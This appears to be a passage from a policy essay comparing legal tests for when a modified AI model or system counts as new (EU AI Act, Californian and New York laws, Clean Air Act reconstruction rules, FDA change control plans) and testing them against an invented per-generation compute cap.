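Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. They don't have to repeat tests on parts of the product that the change didn't affect, but they must be able to show that it didn't affect them. Repairs don't make a product new, even if the spare part works better than the original because technology has improved. Software updates count as maintenance too, unless they could affect whether the product meets the requirements.

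In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission quotes only a one-sentence summary of the Blue Guide test, under which a product may be new after "important changes or overhauls" to its performance, purpose or type. The summary omits the test's conditions about risk and foresight. A significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk can satisfy the Commission's standard for outside modifiers, so a company that made a model much better at translation, but no more dangerous, could become its provider. Under the full Blue Guide test, the improved model would probably not be a new product.

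### Substantial modification of high-risk AI systems

The AI Act follows the Blue Guide more closely in its rules for high-risk AI systems. A system is a working product, such as a program for screening job applicants, and usually contains a model and other software. The high-risk class covers uses in fields such as recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and medical devices.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system should count as a new AI system after a change that may affect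 its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

Under the 2024 wording of Article 43(4) on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if its current user keeps using it. (Amendments in July 2026 changed parts of Article 43.) Under Article 25, someone other than the original provider becomes the system's provider by substantially modifying it or by putting an ordinary system to a high-risk use. CERRE gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool by writing instructions for a general chat system. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't changed the model's weights.

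No amount of compute appears in any of this. The test depends on what the system is for and whether it still meets the requirements, so it can cover a cheap change that the one-third test would miss. It is also much harder to apply. CERRE works through the case of a retailer with a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos, the modification is probably substantial. These changes are less clear:

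- The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the tool regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It lowers the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, using settings the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which greatly affects the tool's accuracy.

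The last of these could happen to thousands of products at once when a developer updates a popular model. The updated model would still count as the same model under the EU's lifecycle rule, but each company that built a high-risk system on it would have to decide whether its system was now new.

In a paper, CERRE asked the European Commission to include criteria and lists of examples in the guidelines the Commission was still preparing in June 2026. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the paper's series. Companies like these have an obvious interest in predictable rules, but the hard cases are real.

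Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, a security update that reduces risk without altering the product's intended purpose is not a substantial modification (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). This holds even if the update changes how the product performs, provided that its sole purpose is to reduce risk. An update that also adds unrelated features therefore doesn't qualify for this exception. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification has no such exception, and CERRE reads it as covering changes that lower risk as well as changes that raise it.

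### Changes planned in advance

A change that the provider planned for in the initial conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. Article 43(4) applies this to systems that keep learning after release, which can adapt without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in its technical documentation. For example, the provider of the recruiting tool could state that it will retrain the tool every three months on new applications and keep the difference in error rates between men and women below two percentage points.

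The exemption benefits providers that plan changes in advance, but it also lets them influence how often they face a new assessment. A broad initial assessment takes more work but leaves more room for later changes, and CERRE describes the choice between a broad and a narrow one as strategic. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider also carries out the assessment without an outside body. It both defines the permitted range of changes and judges whether a particular change falls within it. An authority can challenge that judgement, but only after it learns of the change.

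### Systems that are already in use

The EU's high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). A system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly on or after that date.

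Recital 177 of the Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is hard to apply to older systems, because a substantial modification is one that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and an older system may never have had such an assessment. The provider could cite its old design documents to argue that it had always planned to retrain the system. A regulator could answer that the plan shouldn't count because nobody had assessed it against the Act's requirements.

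Older general-purpose models have to comply by August 2027 whether or not anyone changes them. The transition rule for high-risk systems lets a private company keep running an old recruiting tool until the tool is significantly changed. The usual EU rule for physical products is stricter. Every washing machine that a manufacturer sells after new requirements apply must meet them, even if the design is ten years old. That rule is hard to apply to software, because a new customer may use the same copy on the same server as everyone else.

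### Rebuilding half a plant

American air-pollution law has long exempted existing plants from new emission standards unless their owners modify or rebuild them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets these standards for new industrial plants under the Clean Air Act, in a set of rules that dates to December 1971 (eCFR's *Standards of Performance for New Stationary Sources*). Without a rule on rebuilding, an owner could replace an old plant piece by piece and end up with an essentially new plant that didn't have to meet the new standards.

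The reconstruction rule of December 1975, which is still in force, deals with this. Under eCFR's *§ 60.15 Reconstruction*, an owner has reconstructed a plant if

R / N > 0.5

and it is technologically and economically feasible for the plant to meet the new standards. R is the capital cost of the replacement components and N is what a comparable, entirely new plant would cost. If a new plant costs $200 million, the owner can spend up to $100 million on components. Above that, the old plant has to meet the standards for new ones, even if its emissions haven't risen at all.

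The EPA uses its judgement to decide whether a plant that exceeds the 50% figure counts as new. The owner must notify the EPA 60 days before work begins, or as soon as practicable, and the EPA decides within 30 days of receiving the information it needs. It considers the cost, how long the plant will last after the work, how much the replaced components contribute to emissions, and any technical or economic obstacles to compliance. Under the EU's one-third test, an outside modifier first has to judge for itself whether it is a provider, and if it decides that it isn't, the AI Office may never learn of the modification.

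The Clean Air Act's reconstruction rule also uses a different denominator from the European one-third test. It compares the cost of the work with the cost of a comparable plant today, while the one-third test compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used to train the original model. For AI, the two approaches could give very different results because training methods improve. Suppose a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a developer could now train an equally capable one with 2 × 10²⁴. A modification of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 15% of the original compute but 75% of the compute needed for a comparable new model. The modifier would not count as a provider under the European test, but the case would go to a regulator under a test modelled on the reconstruction rule.

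The current cost seems the better measure of how much somebody has rebuilt, but it is harder to determine for a model than for industrial equipment. An engineer can get quotes for boilers and pumps, while nobody knows exactly how much compute a comparable model would take without training one. A regulator could only estimate the compute, and the modifier would have a strong incentive to dispute the estimate.

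### Adding up successive replacements

A test based on a share of the original needs a rule for combining several changes. The general reconstruction rule doesn't include one, but the EPA has added one to its standards for particular industries. Under eCFR's *§ 60.506 Reconstruction*, which covers equipment for loading fuel, the owner adds up the cost of all replacement programmes that begin within any two-year period. A programme begins when the owner starts the work or signs a contract for it, so prolonging a programme doesn't remove its cost from the total. The EPA used the same two-year period in a standard it published in May 2024, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024).

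If an owner begins replacing components worth 30% of the cost of a new plant in January and another 30% in December of the following year, the total is 60% and the plant may count as reconstructed. But an owner who begins a 30% replacement programme every 25 months never begins two in the same period. The fourth would begin a little over six years after the first, and by its end the owner would have spent 120% of the cost of a new plant without ever passing 50% under the rule.

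The fuel-loading standard also leaves some frequently replaced parts out of the calculation, such as pump seals, gaskets and flexible hoses. Owners have to replace these anyway, so counting them would bring ordinary maintenance closer to the threshold.

The one-third test has neither feature. If several companies modified a model in turn, a two-year period would help only if each company knew about the earlier modifications, as a plant's owner normally knows about earlier work on the plant.

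### The 20% rule that a court struck down

Another part of the Clean Air Act, New Source Review, requires the owner of a large plant to get a permit before making a change that significantly increases the plant's emissions. In 2003 the EPA adopted an exemption for replacing equipment with its functional equivalent. The owner would need no permit if the work cost no more than 20% of the cost of replacing the whole process unit (the group of equipment that makes a product) and did not change the unit's basic design. The exemption applied even if emissions rose because the repaired unit could run for more hours.

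A federal appeals court suspended the EPA's exemption for cheap changes before it took effect and struck it down in March 2006, in *New York v. EPA*. The Clean Air Act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions, and the court held that the EPA could not read "any" to exclude cheap ones.

The 50% and 20% rules are both share-of-cost tests, but the 50% rule extends the standards to rebuilt plants even if their emissions have not increased, while the 20% rule would have exempted plants even if their emissions had increased. A share-of-cost test is much easier to defend as an addition to an effects-based test than as a replacement for one.

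In practice, the European one-third test is closer to the 20% rule. It mainly reassures modifiers who stay below the threshold, including some who have greatly changed a model's abilities or risks. It is less vulnerable to legal challenge than the 20% rule, because the AI Act has no phrase like "any physical change" and the Commission calls its figure indicative.

### Did owners keep old plants running?

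A law that is stricter for new equipment gives owners a reason to keep old equipment. Suppose a new plant costs $200 million, the equipment needed to meet the new standards costs $40 million, and an owner is planning a $110 million overhaul. By cutting the overhaul to $99 million, the owner stays below the threshold and avoids the $40 million. The plant is then less efficient than it could have been, and the new standards don't reduce its pollution.

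Some evidence suggests that this kind of incentive affected electricity companies. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, 1993) studied 44 American utilities between 1969 and 1983 and found that regulation had increased the average age of their equipment, but did not find that the greater age had significantly increased emissions. The study covered one industry under several overlapping rules, so it can't show how owners responded to the 50% threshold in particular.

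Providers of high-risk AI systems will have a similar incentive to leave old systems unchanged from December 2027. A company might not fix a biased recruiting tool because the correction would be a significant change and would bring the whole system under the Act. Competition will probably limit this more than it did for power stations, since customers notice when software is years out of date. But a model's weights don't wear out and need replacing as a boiler does, so an old system that still does its job could remain exempt for a very long time.

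### Agreeing changes with the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily requires new authorisation for a change to a medical device that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That would be slow and expensive for AI software that its maker wants to retrain regularly. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the maker can agree future changes with the FDA in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan" submitted with its original application.

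The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that detects lung tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker does not need to apply again to release an update that passes the test.

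A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't describe it, or if the update fails the agreed tests. The plan also can't give the device a new intended use, so the maker could not use it to turn the tumour detector into a program that recommends treatment. For changes outside the plan, the ordinary rules determine whether the maker needs a new authorisation. The maker will usually need one to change the plan itself.

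This is stricter than the AI Act's exemption for planned changes in one respect, because the regulator approves the plan before the maker relies on it. The AI Act requires only some providers to have an outside body check their assessment.

Even a good change control plan covers only the device it describes. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on newer patients, as the plan allows, and its accuracy improves. But a "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, so the unchanged alarm system may become less reliable. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, although patients may be less safe. This problem is harder to manage with general-purpose models, because their developers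 can't know every product that depends on a particular version.

### What carries over to AI models

The two-year period in the Clean Air Act rules suits a plant that runs for decades, but not a model that its developer updates every few weeks. Suppose a developer adds 3% of a model's original training compute every month, or 72% over two years. The twelfth update would pass a one-third threshold, although it might be no more important than the eleventh. With a six-month period, the total would never exceed 18%, so the developer could continue forever without passing the threshold. The period would therefore matter more than the threshold.

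Counting from the last full assessment would avoid that choice. The developer in the example would assess the model after the twelfth update and then restart the count at zero. It could not escape the assessment by working more slowly.

The exclusion for frequently replaced parts carries over less well to AI models. The EPA can list gaskets and hoses because their functions are well known and replacing them doesn't turn a facility into a different kind of facility. A small round of fine-tuning may correct a model's grammar or remove its refusals, and both can use the same amount of compute. A list of routine changes to a model would therefore have to define them by their effects, such as no increase in scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and someone would have to run those tests after each change.

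Change control plans depend even more on knowing what to test. The maker of a tumour detector can measure the detection rate and the number of false alarms, and the intended use limits what else could go wrong. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems also usually have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. A developer could still agree a plan with the regulator for a few serious risks. The plan might allow updates without a new review as long as the model stayed below set scores on tests of cyberattack and biological-weapons skills. This would cover the risks that the developer and regulator had thought of, but a new training method could give the model an ability that no test in the plan measured.

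## The tests applied to a per-generation limit

No per-generation limit is in force, so the only way to try the existing tests on one is to make one up. This rule is invented for the purpose, and nobody has proposed it:

1. A new generation may have at most four times the cumulative training compute of its predecessor.
2. At least twelve months must pass between one generation's release and the next.

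The factor of four is what Anthropic once used to decide when a model needed a fresh assessment, and twelve months is just a round number. The cap is based on compute because most of the legal tests are.

Suppose a developer releases a model in January that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its successor may then have up to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and can come out the following January. The developer, or somebody else, makes one of four changes:

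- reinforcement learning with 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5% of the original compute;
- six successive updates, each adding 30% of the compute accumulated so far;
- a distilled student with 30 billion parameters, which takes about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP including the teacher's answers, as in the earlier example;
- a fresh pre-training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that starts from random weights and uses better data and algorithms.

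The table again uses a price of $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. The SB 53 row for outsiders counts only the outsider's own compute, which is the better reading of that law. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act share a row for original developers because they define a frontier model the same way.

| Test | Reinforcement learning, 5% | Six updates of 30% | Distilled student | Fresh run of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
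| Compute as a multiple of the first model's | 1.05 | 4.8 | 0.02 | 1 |
| EU, original developer | Same model | Same model throughout | New model, if it had its own large pre-training run | New model |
| EU, outsider | Not a provider | Depends which model is the "original" | Provider of its own model | Provider of its own model |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), anyone | Not a new covered model | Six new covered models | Not covered | New covered model |
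| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, original developer | New report if the change is substantial | Up to six new reports | Not a frontier model | New frontier model |
| SB 53, outsider | No duties | Duties once its own compute passes 10²⁶ | Not a frontier model | New frontier model |
| RAISE Act as signed (since replaced) | No rule for fine-tuning | No rule for fine-tuning | Too cheap to count | New frontier model |

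Only the fresh run counts as a new model under every test, although it uses no more compute than the first model and so is far below the fourfold cap. The six updates exceed the cap, but in the EU they count as one model for the original developer, while under SB 1047 they would have counted as six new ones.

None of the tests automatically counts the model as new after the reinforcement learning, even though DeepSeek-R1 showed how much a run of about that relative size can change a model. The European Commission's April 2025 draft would have counted it as new, because 10²⁵ FLOP is well above both of the draft's thresholds.

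### The chain of updates

Each update adds 30% to the previous version's compute, so no update adds as much as a third of its immediate predecessor's compute. After *n* updates, total compute has grown by a factor of 1.3ⁿ, which is about 4.8 after six updates.

| Update | Compute added (10²⁶ FLOP) | New total (10²⁶ FLOP) | All additions as a share of the first model | Total as a multiple of the first model |
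|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 30% | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 3.38 | 69% | 1.69 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.39 | 120% | 2.20 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 5.71 | 186% | 2.86 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 7.43 | 271% | 3.71 |
| 6 | 2.23 | 9.65 | 383% | 4.83 |

The second update already exceeds one third of the first model, adding 39% on its own and 69% together with the first update. If each update is instead measured against the previous version, none ever exceeds one third.

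The European Commission compares an outsider's modification with "the original model" but doesn't specify which model that is after several companies have modified it in turn. If six companies make one update each, the natural reading is that each company's original model is the version it downloaded. The one-third threshold then rises with each update, because a model's total compute includes the compute used to train the weights it was built on. The first company could add about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP before it became a provider, and the sixth could add nearly 2.5 × 10²⁶. The sixth update in the table uses more compute than the first model did but is still below the threshold.

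With updates of just under a third, a fifth update would be enough to break the fourfold cap, since (4/3)⁵ is about 4.2.

The Californian tests give different results for the chain. Every update exceeds SB 1047's fixed figure of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so each company would have become a developer with full duties. Under SB 53, the first two companies would have no duties because each uses less than 10²⁶ FLOP itself, while the other four would each be frontier developers. If a single outsider made all the updates, its own compute would pass 10²⁶ FLOP during the second update.

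### Choosing the convenient label

Under the EU's lifecycle rule, the original developer can release all six updates during the first year. They count as the same model, so neither the twelve-month interval nor the cap on new generations applies. By December the model has 4.8 times its original compute.

The following January, the developer releases a real successor and has to identify its predecessor. If the predecessor is the latest version of the old model, the successor may use up to four times 9.65 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 3.9 × 10²⁷. That is 19 times the compute of the model on sale a year earlier, although the rule was meant to allow only four times. If the predecessor is the first version, the successor may use only 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than the updated old model has already used.

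A test like SB 1047's has the opposite effect because it counts each update as a new generation. The developer has to wait a year before each one and needs six years to reach 4.8 times the original compute, even though the cap would have let it multiply its compute by four every year. A sensible developer would stop releasing moderate updates and save its improvements for one large jump each year, which is probably the hardest pattern for regulators to prepare for.

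SB 53's approach would be the easiest to exploit, because the developer writes the criterion for a substantial modification. The developer could write a criterion that its updates never met, then argue that the last update was a new baseline. A legislator could require developers to use the same label for both purposes. That would prevent the nineteenfold jump, but a developer that labeled every update the same model could still add unlimited compute.

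The fresh run shows that the cap doesn't account for better training methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of the same size a year later is equivalent to using three times as much compute with the old methods, and a run four times as large is equivalent to using twelve times as much. A single invention can bring a larger gain than the yearly average. The same research put the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at a factor of 7.2. Without increasing its actual compute, a developer with a comparable invention could make the equivalent of a sevenfold jump and still comply with the fourfold cap.

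### Fixing the baseline by date

The simplest fix is to stop a new release from resetting the baseline. The January model stays the baseline for the whole year, and the developer counts all the compute that went into each version. Any version released before the next January may have a total of at most 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The fifth update is within the limit at 7.43 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the sixth has to wait until the anniversary, when whatever the developer has on sale becomes the new baseline.

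Adding up changes over a set period works better for a limit on the pace of AI development than for American air-pollution rules on rebuilt plants. A plant owner can avoid the air-pollution standards altogether by spreading the rebuilding over many years, whereas a developer that spreads out its updates in the same way has slowed down, which is the limit's purpose.

A developer could still release a fourfold update on the last day of one year and another on the first day of the next, increasing its compute sixteenfold in two days. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each release with the version on sale twelve months earlier. But a developer whose January model was a fourfold jump would then have no room for any update until the following January. The sixteenfold jump seems the smaller problem, because the developer would have to wait a year after it, and average growth could not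 stay above fourfold a year.

A fixed baseline deals with the chain of updates but not the other three changes. The reinforcement learning uses only a sixtieth of the year's allowance of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, however much it improves the model. The distilled student and the fresh run don't descend from the January model's weights, and both are far below the ceiling anyway.

### Recording where a model came from

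Cumulative counting also fails if nobody knows what to add up. In a chain of six companies, the last may know only the version it downloaded. The second fix is a lineage record that accompanies every release. It lists the weights the developer started from, the models it merged, the teacher models whose outputs it trained on, and the compute and date of each step.

Such a record would show the sixth company that the version it wanted to modify had already used 7.43 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the 8 × 10²⁶ ceiling. The company could then add about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a quarter of what it had planned, or start from the third version, which leaves room for 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last company in line is free to choose its starting point, and the model does contain the earlier companies' work, so the limit is less unfair to that company than it may seem.

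The record would not be entirely new, since OpenAI's public training summaries already have an entry for model dependencies. To count the compute behind reused weights, as the European Commission expects for the largest models, developers also need to know where those weights came from. The record needn't add a teacher's training compute to the total, because the teacher would be listed only to alert the regulator that a small model may have abilities far beyond what its own training compute would suggest.

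A record of descent makes it possible to count changes to weights cumulatively and to identify which student models are worth testing, but it does not limit anything on its own. It adds little for a model trained from scratch, which has no ancestors unless its developer used teacher models.

### Measuring the gain

The third repair is to measure what the model can do. Before release, the developer tests the new version against the baseline. If it exceeds the permitted gain, the developer has to wait until the anniversary to release it, whether the gain came from reinforcement learning, distillation, merging or a new training run. Otherwise, it can go on sale at once.

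To keep the factor of four, the regulator could measure the gain as the increase in compute the developer would have needed to reach the same scores with last year's methods. If methods improve threefold in a year, the fresh run of equal size is a threefold gain and complies. The developer could then increase its raw compute by only a third before reaching the cap. An invention worth a factor of 7.2 would exceed the cap with no extra compute. The reinforcement learning would have to wait only if it was worth more than a fourfold increase in compute, and the 5% figure would no longer matter.

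This is the only repair that deals with all four changes, but it has the serious drawback of applying only after a model has been trained. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that limits on capabilities would be ideal, but that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. MIRI wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A limit that applies after training isn't enough for that purpose, because a single model that its developer can't contain would defeat the purpose.

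The argument is weaker against a rule about release dates, because the developer can train the model, measure it and keep it off the market until the anniversary. But the developer could use the model internally in the meantime, including to build the next one, which is why Amodei proposed a waiting period. If internal use is the main worry, the measured gain would also have to trigger limits on it as soon as testing was complete.

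A developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, so a compute ceiling can stop a run that is too large. Testing after the run can then catch models that gained more capability than expected from their compute.

### A separate allowance for post-training

The fourth repair limits post-training directly, so that a developer can't turn a small permitted model into a much better one through updates. One detailed proposal already contains such a limit. In 2025, Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published a draft treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set three thresholds:

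| Kind of training | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²² | The run needs approval and monitoring |
| Any post-training run | 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Any training run | 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same figures. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

The separate cap exists because of models already in circulation. By the team's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using the published models, but they can stop large modifications, because those need many specialised chips, which the treaty would put under supervision.

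The draft also settles whether a second large training run on existing weights counts as pre-training, which the EU's guidelines leave open. It treats any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, whatever the size or method of the training. A developer therefore can't avoid the lower cap by calling the work a new foundational run.

In this section's example, the cap is 0.05% of the first model's compute, and the reinforcement learning run is 100 times the cap. The cap is less strict for smaller models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the cap is about 3% of that. If the reinforcement learning for R1 took 5% of V3's compute, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the treaty would have prohibited it too, but the run would have exceeded the cap by much less.

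The cap applies to each run, however, and the treaty text has no rule for adding several runs together. A developer could propose ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each and add nearly ten times the cap in total. MIRI later wrote that people would be free to post-train old models "up to" the threshold, which could mean a total for each model, but the treaty's wording refers to single runs.

Other parts of the draft make this gap less important. Each of those ten runs would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could refuse the series. Runs above 10²² FLOP could also use only techniques on an approved list, which would rule out new training methods even in small runs. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, but a cluster outside the monitored facilities could have no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips. A developer could do a hundred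 of these smaller runs in a row, but MIRI estimates that such a cluster would take 730 days to perform the 10²⁴ operations.

A per-generation limit without inspectors would need to apply to the combined compute of all post-training runs. Suppose the invented rule allowed post-training to add at most 10% of the pre-training compute each year, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the first model. The developer could do the 5% reinforcement learning twice, but not even the first of the six updates. A percentage limit seems better than a fixed one here, because it leaves small and large models similar room relative to their pre-training compute.

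This allowance has the same flaw as the other compute limits, since a run that fits within it can still transform the model. It could also change how developers work without slowing them much, because they could move reinforcement learning or special data into the pre-training run, where the larger allowance applied. The treaty's definition by date prevents this for old models but not for future ones, and most of the important models will be future ones if the limit allows new generations.

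### Should fine-tuning renew the allowance?

Under the invented rule, a new generation gives the developer a fresh allowance of up to four times the compute of the last one. The argument for never letting fine-tuning renew the allowance is based on the limit's purpose, to give governments and others time to prepare for more capable models. A developer can fine-tune a model whenever it likes, so if fine-tuning renewed the allowance, the developer would decide how quickly the limit rose.

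Fine-tuning need not be exempt from the limit. If the baseline is fixed by date, each update uses part of the year's allowance, which renews only on the anniversary. The developer can release an update without waiting unless the allowance is exhausted or the measured gain is too large. It also has no reason to argue about whether version 4.1 is a new model, because its allowance is the same either way.

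Neither fine-tuning nor a fresh training run should renew the allowance. Some fine-tuning arguably does produce a new generation. When a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, users may see a bigger improvement than they did between earlier models with different names. It would be odd to let a modest fresh run renew the allowance but not this. A fixed baseline treats both the same way. If the measured gain from a large round of reinforcement learning exceeds the cap, the developer has to wait for the anniversary, after which the improved model becomes the baseline like any other.

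So fine-tuning alone should neither start a new generation nor exempt a model from the limit. The same should apply to student models and merged models, for the reasons given in their sections. Four practical objections remain.

Safety fixes are the most urgent changes, and a strict definition of a new model would delay them. A fixed baseline rarely causes such delays, since a correction that takes 10²³ FLOP uses one six-thousandth of the year's allowance. But a developer might have used the whole allowance by the time it finds the flaw. The rule could let it release the correction immediately and test it afterwards, provided the corrected version scores no higher than the old one on the abilities the limit covers. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exception for security updates, and Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's technical body authorise training for safety evaluations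 and other activities its head considers safe.

The exemption would sometimes fail, because a correction that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. The developer would then have to find a narrower correction or disable the affected feature. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some of their allowance in reserve, although competition will discourage them from doing so.

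The second objection is that small modifiers would have to keep records and run tests they can't afford. Applying the rules only above a minimum amount of compute would exempt nearly all of them. The treaty's lowest threshold of 10²² FLOP would be a reasonable start, because reaching it takes about a week on 16 H100s, which cost around half a million dollars in total in 2025. Hobbyists who merge or lightly fine-tune models would stay far below it.

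By the estimate above, the reinforcement learning behind R1 used about 15 times this minimum, so the limit would still have covered it. If methods improve threefold a year, the same change would take less than 10²² FLOP after about two and a half years. The regulator would have to lower the minimum to keep covering such changes, and eventually the limit would apply to ordinary users.

The rule must also specify who is responsible for a modification above the minimum. The EU doesn't say who is responsible for modifications below one-third, which Orrick takes to imply that the original provider is, even though it didn't make them. New York's amended law is similarly unclear about companies that fine-tune other people's models. According to DWT, companies that only use, host or build applications on those models aren't frontier developers, but that list doesn't include fine-tuning. Under a per-generation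 limit, whoever releases a version should be responsible for it. Otherwise an outsider could use up the original developer's allowance by modifying its open model.

Unreliable measurement is harder to deal with. If a developer's compute estimate for each of two models may be off by 30%, as the EU's guidelines allow, a reported fourfold increase could really be between 2.2-fold and 7.4-fold. Much of this error cancels in a chain of updates by one developer, as it does in ordinary fine-tuning. A regulator could also require better estimates near the cap, or check them against records of chip use. MIRI counts this kind of check among the advantages of compute limits.

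Capability tests have worse problems. MIRI notes that they often predict poorly how a model will behave outside the test, and that testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. A developer that wants to avoid a wait has no reason to try very hard to bring out those abilities. An independent evaluator would help, and so would testing the old and new versions with the same tools and budget, since the limit depends on the difference between them. But a test can't measure an ability that nobody thought to include. The best available response is to use both measures, because one may reveal that a result on the other is misleading. That makes evasion harder, but both measures would still be inaccurate, and a cap as precise as "four times" would still produce many disputes.

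Finally, companies may hide where their models came from. A company that secretly started from a rival's weights could leave the rival's compute out of the total. A regulator with access to both sets of weights can detect this by comparing them, because fine-tuned copies usually remain close to the original. Distillation leaves less evidence, although the developer of the teacher model may have logs of unusually heavy use.

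A company would falsify its records mainly to understate compute, so the regulator should also check the measured gain. If everyone measures against the best model already released, the regulator can calculate the gain from scores alone, without knowing the model's ancestors. A company that hides an ancestor also has to explain how it trained such a good model. If it claims to have done a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run itself, that would have taken about 112 million chip-hours, which the regulator can compare with the company's chips and cloud bills. If it claims to have used far less compute, it would need a training method much better than anyone else's, which the regulator can ask to see.
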